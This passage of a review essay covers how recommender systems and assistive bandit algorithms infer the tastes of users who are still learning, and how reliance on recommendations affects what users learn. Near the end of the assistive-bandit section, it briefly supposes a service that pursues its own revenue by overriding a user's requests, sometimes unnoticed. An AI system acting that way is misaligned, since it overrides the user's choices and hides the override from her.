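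To find the best option, the observer can guess that it is whatever the user chose last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most one point more in total than the user's own choices do. This is reassuring only if the user learns well. If the A/B user has wrongly given up on B, the observer will keep guessing A for as long as she keeps choosing it.

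A stronger result holds for a learner who follows a Boltzmann choice rule and whose estimates converge to the truth. She keeps picking worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are, so in the long run an observer can infer the rewards from how often she picks each option. With β = 1, for example, an observer who sees her pick pop 73% of the time and folk 27% can infer that pop is worth one point more. This requires that the observer know β and that she keep sampling every option.

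Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead try to infer what the learner currently believes. They argue that an observer can recover only these beliefs without additional information, because they drive her choices. They study learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each option's estimated reward and the uncertainty about it. A learner's uncertainty depends on how often she has tried each option, not on the rewards she received, so an observer who knows her prior and the noise in the rewards can calculate it from the record of her choices. If he also knows her current choice probabilities, he can calculate the differences between her reward estimates.

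For the listener who wrongly expects 4 from jazz, a method of this kind is meant to recover her belief that jazz is two points below pop, not how much she actually values each. The calculation also becomes unstable once a learner picks one option almost every time, because small and large gaps in her estimates then produce nearly the same behaviour. The method cannot work on the greedy A/B user, whose choices are never random. It also takes many choices to estimate the probabilities. In one simulation by Petriconi and colleagues, the learner made at least 500 choices before each update of her beliefs, which gave the observer time to count them. A listener who updates after every record gives the observer only one choice per set of beliefs. They did find that the error stayed bounded in a simulation where the observer assumed a moderately wrong rule for turning beliefs into choices.

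### A recommender that gives its users experience first

All of these observers only watch the user, but a recommender can also affect what she knows, and therefore how much her next choice reveals about what she wants. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) build a recommender that does this in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*.

In their model, as in Rafieian and Zuo's, the user's enjoyment of an item is a weighted sum of its features. Here there are d features, and neither the user nor the system knows their weights. In each round the system offers her two items. She picks the one that looks better to her, finds out how much she enjoys it and updates her estimate of the weights. The system sees only which item she picked.

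Yao and colleagues don't specify how she learns. They require only that her estimates become accurate for the kinds of item she has consumed. In the simplest case, where every item belongs to a single kind, her error about a kind of item after t rounds is at most about

c × t^γ / √n

where n is the number of items of that kind she has consumed, c is a constant, and γ is a number from 0 up to 1/2. With γ near 0 she learns about as efficiently as a statistician running a regression. With a larger γ, the same experience teaches her less. She may also add a bonus to unfamiliar items out of curiosity, or a penalty out of caution, and she may change her mind about this from round to round. The size of these adjustments has a similar limit with its own exponent, and γ stands for the larger of the two. A quick learner who reacts erratically to unfamiliar items can therefore be as hard to learn from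 as a slow one.

The algorithm tracks a region that contains every set of weights still consistent with her choices. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that is longest in the direction where her weights are least certain.

1. The system finds two items whose comparison would divide the region through its centre, along one of its longest directions. If she knew her own weights, her pick would show which half contains them.
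2. Before offering them, the system calculates how far her inexperience could have shifted her answer. If the possible shift is small enough, it offers the pair, and after her pick it discards part of the region, leaving a margin for her error.
3. If the possible shift is too large, it asks something else. It offers two items that both contain some of what she has experienced least, so that she learns about it whichever she takes. The system draws no conclusion from this pick.
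4. After a set number of rounds it stops both activities and recommends the item that looks best given what remains of the region.

The third step would apply to a user who has misjudged jazz after hearing one record. The system would not count her avoidance of jazz as evidence of her taste until she had heard enough of it to judge.

The user's learning speed enters the guarantee directly. Over T rounds, the system's regret is at most of the order of

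d² × T^(1/2 + γ)

apart from logarithmic factors. If T becomes a hundred times larger, this bound grows tenfold when γ = 0, about 25-fold when γ = 0.2, and about 63-fold when γ = 0.4. As γ approaches 1/2 it grows a hundredfold, which means the average loss per round no longer falls and the system is learning nothing useful. Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √T, so theirs is close to the best possible for fast learners. Whether slow learners have to cost this much is an open question.

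In simulations, the algorithm outperformed three existing methods for learning from pairwise choices. Two of them failed because they treat a user's mistakes as random noise. The third coped with users who started with plenty of experience of every kind of item, but did badly with users who had gaps in their experience, because it cannot fill them. However, the simulated users all followed the model, and the guarantee requires a catalogue dense enough that the system can nearly always find the comparison it needs. The system must also know limits on c, γ and the user's prior experience.

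An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), studies a system that receives even less information, seeing only whether an exploring user accepts or rejects each recommendation. The system can still identify the best option, but the bound on the number of recommendations is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error, so making an error ten times less likely may take ten times as many recommendations. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) considers users whose errors shrink over time, and its lower bound on regret is of the same order as earlier bounds for errors that an adversary chooses freely. Waiting for users to improve may therefore not make the system's problem easier. In that model the limit on errors depends only on how much time has passed, whereas Yao and colleagues' system can reduce errors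 by choosing what the user tries.

### When the model of learning is wrong too

A sceptic could accept that real users learn but doubt that modelling their learning helps. Nobody knows exactly how a given listener learns, so the service has to assume some strategy, and assuming the wrong one may be no better than ignoring learning altogether.

Work on other kinds of modelling error gives some support to this worry. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person was biased in some other way damaged inference far more than the bias itself did. An observer who knows that a person is short-sighted can easily infer what she wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines observers who are wrong about which options a person could have chosen. Some of these errors do little harm, but in the most extreme case the observer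 infers nearly the opposite of the truth. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that even a small error in the model can in theory cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model does lead to better inference.

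The five-choice simulations can't show whether a wrong model of learning is better than noisy optimality, because they compare noisy optimality only with the correct model. Another of Chan and colleagues' simulations provides better evidence. In it, an assistant acted on its inferences, and a wrong model of learning gave better results than noisy optimality in 16 of 20 mismatched pairings, though all the learners were simple programs.

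The A/B example suggests why a wrong model of learning can still be useful. Suppose the observer assumes that the user follows Thompson sampling, when in fact she is greedy. A Thompson sampler would pick A with probability 0.75 each time if B had failed, and 0.25 if B had succeeded. Nine picks of A are 3⁹, or 19,683, times as likely after a failure as after a success. The observer again concludes that B almost certainly failed once, and again puts the chance that B is better at 25%. The two strategies differ in many ways, but both imply that the nine later choices followed from one bad result, a connection the noisily optimal model leaves out.

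He can also combine the two models. If he starts out thinking she is equally likely to be the greedy learner or the noisily optimal user, her ten choices are evidence that she is the learner. A user who already knew that A was better would have had only a 5% chance of starting with B. He ends up 97% confident that she is learning and gives B a 24% chance of being better. Combining models protects him only if one of them is roughly right. Under either model, he would misjudge a listener who loved her one jazz record but saves jazz for the weekend.

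## Helping a learner whose satisfaction the system cannot see

An assistant that misreads the A/B user can change what she tries next, and therefore what she learns and asks for later, whereas an observer would only form a wrong belief about her. Chan and colleagues study this situation with the assistive bandit. In each round, the user proposes an option based on the options played so far and the rewards they gave her. The robot then plays that option or another one, based on all her proposals so far and its own past plays. Only the user sees the reward.

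Regret is measured on the options the robot plays, whatever the user proposed. The robot can always do as well as she would alone by playing each option she proposes. To do better, it has to give her experience she would not have sought, or make better use of her experience than she does. Since the robot learns about the rewards only through her proposals, the pair can't do better than the best possible player of an ordinary bandit problem, who sees every reward.

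### Playing what she asks for most often

Helping is easy if the user already knows what she likes and only makes random errors. The robot plays whichever option she has proposed most often. A few early errors can put a worse option in the lead, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as proposals accumulate, so the expected number of wrong plays stays finite even over unlimited rounds. Chan and colleagues prove that each worse option adds at most

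(gap in average reward) / (√f* − √f)²

to the expected total regret, where f* is how often she proposes the best option and f is how often she proposes the worse one. With a gap of 0.1, as between A and B, a user who proposes the better option 95% of the time loses at most about 0.18 points, ever. If she is right only 55% of the time, the limit is about 20 points. Either way the total stops growing, which no learner can guarantee in an ordinary bandit problem.

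Helping is harder when several people share an assistant. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that watches people who make no errors for a while, then commits to one option. There is no regret with one person, but with several, some combinations of preferences make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This is presumably because people's picks reveal their favourites but not how much each person would mind losing out.

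Playing the most frequent proposal can also fail with a single user if she is still learning. In the first round, the A/B user proposes B and the robot plays it. With probability 0.4, B gives no reward and she proposes A next. The two options are now tied at one proposal each, and if the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest proposal, it plays A. She learns nothing new about B, so she keeps proposing A, and A's lead grows every round. At least four in ten pairs therefore settle permanently on A, the worse option.

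Chan and colleagues' proof uses the same kind of problem, with one option whose average the user knows and one whose average she doesn't. Once she proposes the known option and the robot plays it in the same round, both will keep choosing it forever, and there is a positive chance that this happens when the unknown option is better. A greedy user could also settle on the worse option without a robot. But a designer who assumed she was noisily optimal would expect the robot to correct her errors, when it can actually make this one permanent.

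Their remedy is to schedule some trials in advance. The robot plays each option in its scheduled rounds, whatever the user proposes, and in all other rounds it plays the option she has proposed most often. The scheduled trials never stop, but they become rarer. For example, the robot could play B in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which comes to 100 trials in the first 10,000 rounds.

Because every option keeps getting trials, the user's averages approach the true values. Eventually the best option also looks best to her, she proposes it more than any other, and it takes a permanent lead in the count. Meanwhile, the scheduled trials take up a shrinking share of the rounds, so the average regret per round falls toward zero. This works even if the user isn't a careful learner, as long as she proposes the option with the best average so far more often than any other.

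But the guarantee holds only in the long run, which can be a very long wait. If a user proposes A for the first 1,000 rounds and then changes her mind and starts proposing B, a robot that counts all her proposals equally will keep playing A for roughly another 1,000 rounds. She also has to put up with the scheduled trials. A listener who has stopped asking for jazz may cancel her subscription before the service has played her enough of it.

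### A poor strategy that is easy to assist

Win-stay-lose-shift works badly for a user playing alone. Suppose that option A also gives a reward of either 1 or 0, with probability 0.5 each. She then leaves B after 40% of its plays and A after 50%. In the long run she chooses A, the worse option, in 44% of rounds, and she never improves because she remembers only the last result.

In the assistive bandit, however, this user is the ideal partner. She proposes the option the robot has just played if it paid off, and a different one if it didn't. The robot can therefore work out every reward from her proposals, one round late, and run the best available bandit algorithm on those rewards. It uses her proposals only as reports and doesn't have to follow them. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can achieve the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit problem with win-or-lose rewards.

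A user could achieve the same result by proposing the first option after every win and the second after every loss, which amounts to pressing a like or dislike button. Many services have such buttons, but *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* argues that it is unrealistic to rely on them to reveal the hidden reward, because very few users give detailed feedback.

How well any robot can do without such feedback depends on how much the user's proposals reveal. If there are N options, each equally likely at the start to be the best, and the robot plays a wrong one in round t with probability at most f, then the user's proposals up to that round must carry at least

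(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. One bit is what the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. For a catalogue of 1,024 styles and a robot that is wrong 10% of the time, the requirement is 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 bits. The bound is weak when there are few options. With four it requires 0.8 bits at the same error rate, and with two it requires nothing.

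The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can guess an unknown from partial information. The user can't pass on more than she has observed, so the same bound applies to the information her proposals carry about her experience. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot can't achieve logarithmic regret just by inferring and playing the best option each round. Someone has to make sure she tries the other options often enough to have information about them to pass on.

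### Training a robot for each kind of learner

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on the five simulated learners and the four-option problem from their inference experiment, but let each game run for 50 rounds.

They trained a separate robot for each learner. Each robot was a recurrent neural network whose only inputs were the option it had last played and the learner's current proposal. During training, a program drew success rates at random, simulated the learner and the rewards, and adjusted the network to earn more reward. The program scored the network on these rewards but never gave them to it as input.

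The robots significantly improved the results of all four learners that had room for improvement. Win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of about 7 alone and 3.5 with its robot, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index, the best strategy without assistance. Gittins did slightly worse with help. Its robot could have avoided any harm by copying every proposal, so the loss comes from imperfect training.

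Chan and colleagues then paired each robot with learners it had not been trained for. The table shows the reward gained or lost over the 50 rounds compared with no assistance.

| Actual user | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
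| Win-stay-lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

Robots that assumed a wrong model of learning usually did less damage than robots that assumed noisy optimality, but they often did not help. They left the user better off than she would have been alone in only nine of 20 pairings. The robots that assumed noisy optimality helped just one of the five learners.

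Mistaking a user who knew what she wanted for a learner did less harm than the opposite mistake. Robots that expected a learner still helped her, unless they expected her to follow the Gittins index. A designer who has to guess might choose the robot that expects an ε-greedy learner, which improved the results of every user except the near-optimal Gittins learner. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a handful of programs that Chan and colleagues chose themselves.

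They also measured how much the first five proposals revealed about the best option, for these learners and for variants that chose more or less randomly. Learners whose proposals revealed more had lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). A learner's skill when playing alone predicted the pair's performance less reliably.

### Exploring for her, then watching

So far, the user has proposed an option in every round and the robot has made the final choice. Chan and colleagues tried two other arrangements. In *turn-taking*, the user and the robot choose in alternate rounds. The robot has to act early, when it has little information, and the user has to act late, when she may still make errors even though the best option is clear. In *preemptive* interaction, the robot first decides in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the user choose. It observes her choice only in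 the rounds it leaves to her. A music service with autoplay is probably closest to this arrangement.

The robots trained for preemptive interaction learned to try the options evenly at first, which gave the user a good estimate of each. They then let her choose for a while, watched which option she settled on, and played it themselves for the remaining rounds. When Chan and colleagues trained a robot for a user who already knew the rewards, it skipped the exploration, since she had nothing to learn from it.

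In both arrangements, assistance lowered the regret of the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners, but assistance that ignored the user's learning was nearly always worse than none. Win-stay-lose-shift became much less appealing, though, because the user's choices now took effect. A user who switched after a loss revealed the loss to the robot but also had to spend a round on a random option.

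Researchers have also designed similar routines by hand. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, by Yao and colleagues, presents a two-phase algorithm for a user who rejects an option only when another is clearly better, allowing for her own uncertainty. In the first phase, the system recommends an option repeatedly until she rejects it, then moves on to the next, until she has accepted a set number of recommendations. It doesn't discard any options in this phase, because she doesn't yet have enough experience to judge them and an early rejection may reflect one bad experience. In the second phase, the system always recommends the remaining option she has accepted least often, and it drops an option for good once she rejects it.

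### People with a machine partner

Before the assistive bandit appeared, an overlapping group of researchers had tested teams of humans and AI agents on bandit problems. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) recruited 52 people online to play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. Each pull earned between 0 and 4 points. Everyone played once alone and once with each of four computer agents, in an order that varied from person to person. Before each pull with an agent, participants named a machine, saw which one the agent suggested, and then chose freely.

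The agents differed in how much they explored. One used the standard upper confidence bound method (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average of machines it has tried less. A second used UCB but shrank the bonus to zero by the last pull. The other two picked at random some of the time, one 10% and the other 90%, and otherwise chose the machine with the best average.

Playing alone, people and the standard UCB agent each had an average regret of 23, the version with the shrinking bonus had 22, and the two agents that picked at random had 36 and 40. Only the shrinking-bonus agent improved people's results, and with it the team did better than either partner alone. Its teams beat the standard UCB agent's teams by six points on average, although it was only one point better alone. Teams with the 10% random agent did about as well as teams with standard UCB, even though that agent was 13 points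 worse alone.

People immediately switched to the agent's suggestion on only about 4% of pulls, or roughly once per game. The suggestions seem to have influenced later choices instead. Pandya and colleagues worked out what the shrinking-bonus agent would have suggested in people's solo games, and found that people took 5.4 pulls on average to choose that option. When people could see the suggestions, they took fewer than two. A service that counted only immediate acceptances would have missed nearly all of this influence.

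Pandya and colleagues also suggest that people do best with an agent that explores the way they do. They sorted participants by hand into 21 who explored first and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the shrinking-bonus agent. In the second, 39% did best with the 10% random agent and only 16% with the shrinking-bonus agent. But the second group's average regret was about the same with both agents, so the evidence for matching agents to people is weak.

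Unlike Chan and colleagues' robot, these agents saw every payout, which their methods require. The study therefore tests whether advice helps people who are learning, but not whether a system can help them when it must infer their rewards.

A much larger study restricted people's choices instead of offering advice. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a firefighting game. Each round showed a forest of 100 tiles, some of them burning. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible by putting out one burning tile per turn, after which the fire could spread.

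Straitouri and colleagues trained an AI agent on 150,000 simulated games to score every possible move from 0 to 1. The player could choose only moves that scored within a set distance of the best one, allowing for a small random boost. At a distance of 0, the player could make practically only the AI's top-scoring move, and at 1, any move. The researchers tried many distances in between and found that about 0.1 worked best.

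At the best setting, people's total reward was 29.65% higher than when they played alone and 2.31% higher than the AI's. Because the reward counts tiles that catch fire, the first figure presumably means about 30% fewer tiles lost. Most of that gain came from the AI, which played far better than unaided people. People contributed the 2.31%, which may be slightly overstated because it comes from the setting that turned out best. Still, when neighbouring settings were pooled, restricted players beat the AI by a statistically significant margin.

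Neither study shows whether help weakens people's own judgement, because neither reports whether they play differently once the help is gone. Pandya and colleagues included an unaided game, and because they varied the order, some participants played it after games with an agent. But they used it as a baseline and did not report whether those participants played it differently from people who had not yet had help. In the firefighting study, each person played ten games with a mix of restriction levels, and Straitouri and colleagues report no later unaided phase. Someone could use their published data to compare early unrestricted games with late ones, though ten short games leave little time for a habit to form.

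Longer experiments are hard to run. In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021), people stacked burgers in a laboratory with a robot that could detect only half of the satisfied customers, so some of the rewards were hidden from it. Each person made 20 burgers with each of two algorithms. According to the paper, studying later stages of the collaboration would take many repeated sessions, which was not feasible in the laboratory.

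### Real strategies and shared goals

In the assistive bandit, the robot gets the best results only if it knows how the user learns. According to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, how people explore has been a main research question for two decades, and the answer seems to depend on the task. In *Examining neuroanatomical correlates of win-stay, lose-shift behaviour*, about 850 people repeated a choice after 54% of wins and switched after 44% of losses. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, people repeated a choice after 80% to 87% of wins and switched after 69% to 71% of losses.

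An assistant can learn much less from a user's choices when she doesn't strictly follow win-stay-lose-shift. If wins and losses are equally common, a user who always follows it reveals one full bit about her last reward each time she stays or switches. A user who stayed and switched at the rates in the three-option task would reveal about a fifth of a bit. At the rates in the first study, she would reveal less than a thousandth of a bit, because people were about as likely to stay after a loss as after a win. These rates are group averages, and individuals varied widely, so a system that learned one person's habits could extract more. But it can't count on her choices to reveal her rewards as clearly as the ideal partner's do.

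One response is to estimate how people learn instead of assuming a strategy. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat a person's current beliefs as a hidden state that changes with each observation. They fit a model of that change to recordings of people who are still learning, such as first attempts at controlling a robot arm. In a study with human participants, a robot arm that used such a model helped people control it better. The method still assumes that people act almost optimally given what they currently believe, and a model fitted to one task applies only to that task. Such a model may also be harder to check for tastes, because researchers can measure how heavy a robot arm is but have no independent measure of how much a listener would enjoy jazz.

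Giving a system the user's strategy doesn't guarantee that it will help her much, either. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a user who gives too much weight to losses and to unlikely outcomes. They gave the robot assisting her the exact size of these biases. It could also observe what kind of result each trial produced, but not what that result was worth to her. When the riskier option was better, she earned 82.0 points alone and 84.1 with the robot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the biases, she would have earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, her caution happened to help her, and the robot reduced her earnings from 161.4 points to 159.2.

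Koller and colleagues treat the user's caution as an error to remove. But a listener who avoids uneven records may simply hate bad evenings. If so, a robot that tries to remove her caution is pursuing a goal she doesn't have.

Models of assistance usually exclude this case by definition. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an *assistance game* as one in which a human and an assistant act to maximise the same reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human knows her current preference and the assistant does not, but the assistant sees the reward after every round. This is nearly the reverse of the assistive bandit, where the user sees the rewards but doesn't yet know what she prefers.

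The two sides in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game share a goal, but they still need to develop a common code, because each of the human's actions both earns reward and signals what she wants. The researchers' algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The 63% is a worst case, and many actual problems may be much easier.

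If the system's goals differ from the user's, the features that make the assistive bandit useful also make it risky. Suppose a service earns more when it plays A. It makes the final choice in every round, so it can always play A. The user can see that it overrides her requests for B, but she never gets B and so can't learn what she is losing. Under preemptive interaction, she might not notice an override, because the service acts before she has asked for anything.

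In the firefighting study, Straitouri and colleagues could give the AI the players' own goal because the rules of the game stated it, but nobody can write down in advance what a newcomer to jazz will enjoy. A company that adopted the training method Chan and colleagues used would have to choose what to reward in each simulated trial, and plays and renewals are easier to count than enjoyment.

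## Why users come to rely on recommendations, and what they fail to learn

A listener who can overrule her music service may still accept nearly everything it plays. There is a simple argument that she is right to do so:

1. The service has data on a great many other listeners, so it can predict what she will enjoy better than she can.
2. Its aim is to play what she will enjoy.
3. Following it costs her little.

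Rafieian and Zuo develop this argument most fully. In earlier explanations, users relied on recommendations because searching took effort or because their self-control was weak. Rafieian and Zuo argue that the system's better information is enough to make reliance rational, even for a user who can search without effort and has no self-control problems.

### Choosing alone and following

In their model, a user's enjoyment of an item is a weighted sum of its features plus random error. She starts with a normal prior, which consists of a best guess for each weight and a measure of how uncertain she is about it. After each item she updates both:

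new Σ⁻¹ = old Σ⁻¹ + a aᵀ / σ²

new μ = new Σ × (old Σ⁻¹ × old μ + a × u / σ²)

Here μ is her list of best guesses, Σ is the matrix of her variances and covariances, a is the item's list of features, u is how much she enjoyed it, and σ² is the variance of the random error. Her enjoyment appears only in the second line, so how certain she becomes depends on which items she tried, not on how much she enjoyed them. She learns nothing directly about a feature's weight from an item that lacks that feature.

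The self-exploring user chooses by Thompson sampling. In each round she draws one set of weights at random from her current beliefs and uses it to score each item on its search features, the only ones she can see in advance. She then picks the item with the highest score. The other user takes whatever the system recommends. Both learn by the same rule, so any difference in what they know comes from the items they consumed.

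The system also uses Thompson sampling, but its problem is simpler. Rafieian and Zuo assume that tastes are *low-rank*, meaning that a small number r of hidden factors accounts for how much every user enjoys every item. One factor might correspond roughly to "slow and melancholy", though the factors don't need names. The system has already learned each film's factor scores from earlier viewers' ratings, which reflect the surprise ending as well as the running time. For a new user, it has to learn only her r factor weights.

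### Why the benefit keeps growing

Let g be the average difference in enjoyment between the best item for her and the item that looks best to her on search features, supposing she knows her own weights exactly. Over T rounds, the self-exploring user's expected regret is at least g × T. It exceeds that by at most

√(2 × (σ² + σₓ²) × s × H × T)

where s is the number of search features, σₓ² is the variance in enjoyment that comes from experience features, and H is the entropy of her initial beliefs about which item is best, a measure of how unsure she is. The follower's regret is at most

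√(2 × σ² × r × H′ × T)

where H′ is the system's initial uncertainty about her best item. Subtracting, the benefit of following is at least

g × T − √(2 × σ² × r × H′ × T)

The first term grows in proportion to T and the second only in proportion to the square root of T, so for any g above zero, the first eventually becomes larger than the second.

The benefit may take a while to appear. Rafieian and Zuo use σ = 0.5 and r = 40 as realistic values for films. With these values, 1,000 films, and a system that starts with no information about which one suits her, the guaranteed benefit becomes positive after about 138/g² films. If g is half a point, that is roughly 550 films, or more than five years at two a week. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual benefit could begin much sooner.

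The size of g depends on how much of an item is hidden and how many items there are. If search and experience features contribute independently to enjoyment, each with a standard deviation of 1 across items, g is about 0.77 with 20 items and 1.34 with 1,000. It grows because a larger catalogue is more likely to contain an item that looks ordinary but is very enjoyable.

The benefit of following recommendations grows linearly only if g stays the same forever. This is because the theory assumes that the catalogue is fixed and that the self-exploring user keeps choosing by search features alone, ignoring what she learned from films she has already watched. An ordinary bandit learner would remember which items had turned out well and return to them. Her regret could then grow only logarithmically, and the benefit of following could grow no faster.

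The assumption makes more sense for films, since people seldom want to repeat one. But a follower who seldom repeats films also runs out of her best matches. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, found a similar pattern in Freadom, an app that teaches English to children in India. In a randomised trial with 7,750 students, personalised recommendations in one section of the app raised engagement by 60% in that section and by 14% across the app. The gains came mostly in each user's first weeks and then diminished, while the predicted quality of the remaining matches fell sharply. Although engagement is not the same as enjoyment, this pattern is hard to reconcile with a benefit that grows steadily for as long as she follows recommendations.

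### What other people's data can tell her

Rafieian and Zuo tested whether the system predicts better than the user, using data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose public dataset contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They selected 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films, and set aside 20 of each person's rated films as a test. The system and a simulated version of the person each had to pick the best of the 20. The system was a standard matrix factorisation algorithm trained on 5,040 other users, while the simulated person used each film's average rating and its 50 most common tags.

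The system soon did better than the simulated person, even when she knew her own weights from the start, and it stayed ahead for the rest of the 400 rounds. People with moderately unusual tastes gained the most. The average rating already served mainstream viewers well, and viewers with very unusual tastes had too little in common with anyone else.

The comparison uses a regression on 51 numbers to simulate a person who knows her own preferences. A real viewer also has other information, such as who directed the film, what the trailer showed and what her sister said about it, so the test may exaggerate the system's advantage. On the other hand, the test counts tags such as "great ending" as search features because viewers can read them before watching, which gives the simulated person information that, under the theory, she would not have.

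Evidence from Netflix also supports pooling, though it measures viewing rather than enjoyment. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) modelled viewers' choices using data on two million users and about 7,000 titles. According to the model, replacing the current recommender with matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, would reduce engagement by 4%. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and recommending at random by 16%. Titles of medium popularity benefited most from targeting, much as moderately unusual viewers did on MovieLens. Most of the researchers worked at Netflix, and they decline to make precise claims about how much users gain.

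Other people's data isn't enough if the system merely averages it. In a large online experiment by Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), ratings helped consumers who agreed about quality but not those whose tastes differed. When tastes differed, filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did help. So the argument for following recommendations is strongest where a system can find people who share the user's tastes.

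Rafieian and Zuo assume, rather than show, that the system shares the user's aim. They do this to isolate the effect of information, and they note that a system with different aims would do more harm. That possibility needs separate treatment.

### What ten similar items leave unknown

Following recommendations has a drawback that doesn't show up while the system is working. Suppose a user's enjoyment of a record depends on how much improvisation and how much singing it has. She doesn't know the weight of either attribute in her enjoyment, and her prior for each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The random error also has a variance of 1. One kind of record has one unit of improvisation and no singing, and the other has one unit of singing and no improvisation. Each record she listens to adds 1 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of her estimate of the corresponding weight.

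A user who sees ten items of the first kind ends with variances of 1/11 for improvisation and 1 for singing, while a user who sees five of each kind ends with 1/6 for both. The first user knows slightly more about improvisation than the second but has learned nothing about singing.

Now suppose she has to choose between one item of each kind without help, and picks the one she expects to enjoy more. Averaged over users whose weights follow the prior, her expected loss compared with the better pick is

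(√2 − √v) / √(2π)

where v is the total amount by which the two variances have fallen.

| Items of each kind | Variance of first weight | Variance of second weight | Expected loss when choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1/11 | 1 | 0.184 |
| 9 and 1 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 0.092 |
| 7 and 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.056 |
| 5 and 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.049 |

Ten similar items leave a user with nearly four times the loss of an even mix. Including a single item of the second kind halves that loss, and including three brings her almost level with the even mix. Variety has steeply diminishing returns, so a few items of the second kind are enough to largely preserve her judgement.

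Rafieian and Zuo call the quantity in the last column *counterfactual regret* when they add it up over time. In each round they ask what the user would choose if the system were unavailable in that round only, given everything she has experienced so far, and how much worse that would be than the best item:

counterfactual regret(T) = expected sum over rounds of [utility of the best item − utility of the item she would choose alone]

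This regret is measured in the same units as ordinary regret, so it can be compared with what the user gains by following recommendations. The two regrets are identical for a user who explores on her own, because she always chooses alone.

### Taking the system away some of the time

Rafieian and Zuo used MovieLens data to simulate users who started with the same beliefs and chose films from those the corresponding real person had rated. The follower's actual regret was the lowest, but her counterfactual regret, measured when she had to choose alone, was consistently higher than the self-exploring user's. Her beliefs had also changed less, even when both users began with the experience of 40, 80 or 120 films. The paper plots these differences but doesn't state their size in the text, so it is hard to say how much worse the films she chose alone would be.

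Rafieian and Zuo then made the system unavailable at random with probability p. The user always follows the system at p = 0 and always chooses alone at p = 1. At p = 0.3, her actual regret was similar to that of a user who always follows the system, and her counterfactual regret was similar to that of a user who always chooses alone. Some of these policies led to lower regret than choosing alone on both measures. Rafieian and Zuo suggest that platforms could adopt such a policy at low cost, or that users could impose one on themselves.

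The two-attribute example shows why a few free choices might help so much, but only if the user makes some of them to try what she doesn't know. Thompson sampling leads her to do this. Suppose that after ten items of the first kind, her best guess for its weight is 1. If she draws both weights at random from her beliefs, the unfamiliar kind gets the higher weight about 17% of the time. A greedy user would pick the familiar kind in every free choice and learn nothing new about the other. Rafieian and Zuo cite behavioural research in support of Thompson sampling, but the 30% figure shouldn't be treated as a recommended amount of free choice for people.

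Their study is a working paper. It uses ratings from real people but simulates how users learn, follow recommendations and lose access to them. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that users cancel their subscriptions out of annoyance when the recommendations disappear. Rafieian and Zuo call for a long randomised experiment. Experiments that withdraw help from real people are a separate body of evidence.

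*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) makes a more direct test possible. It records how users expected to rate films they had not seen, how certain they were, and which recommendations they received. Researchers could use it to check whether people who follow recommendations closely are slower than others to get better at predicting what they will enjoy, although the two groups may differ in other ways too.

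### Learning from the recommendation itself

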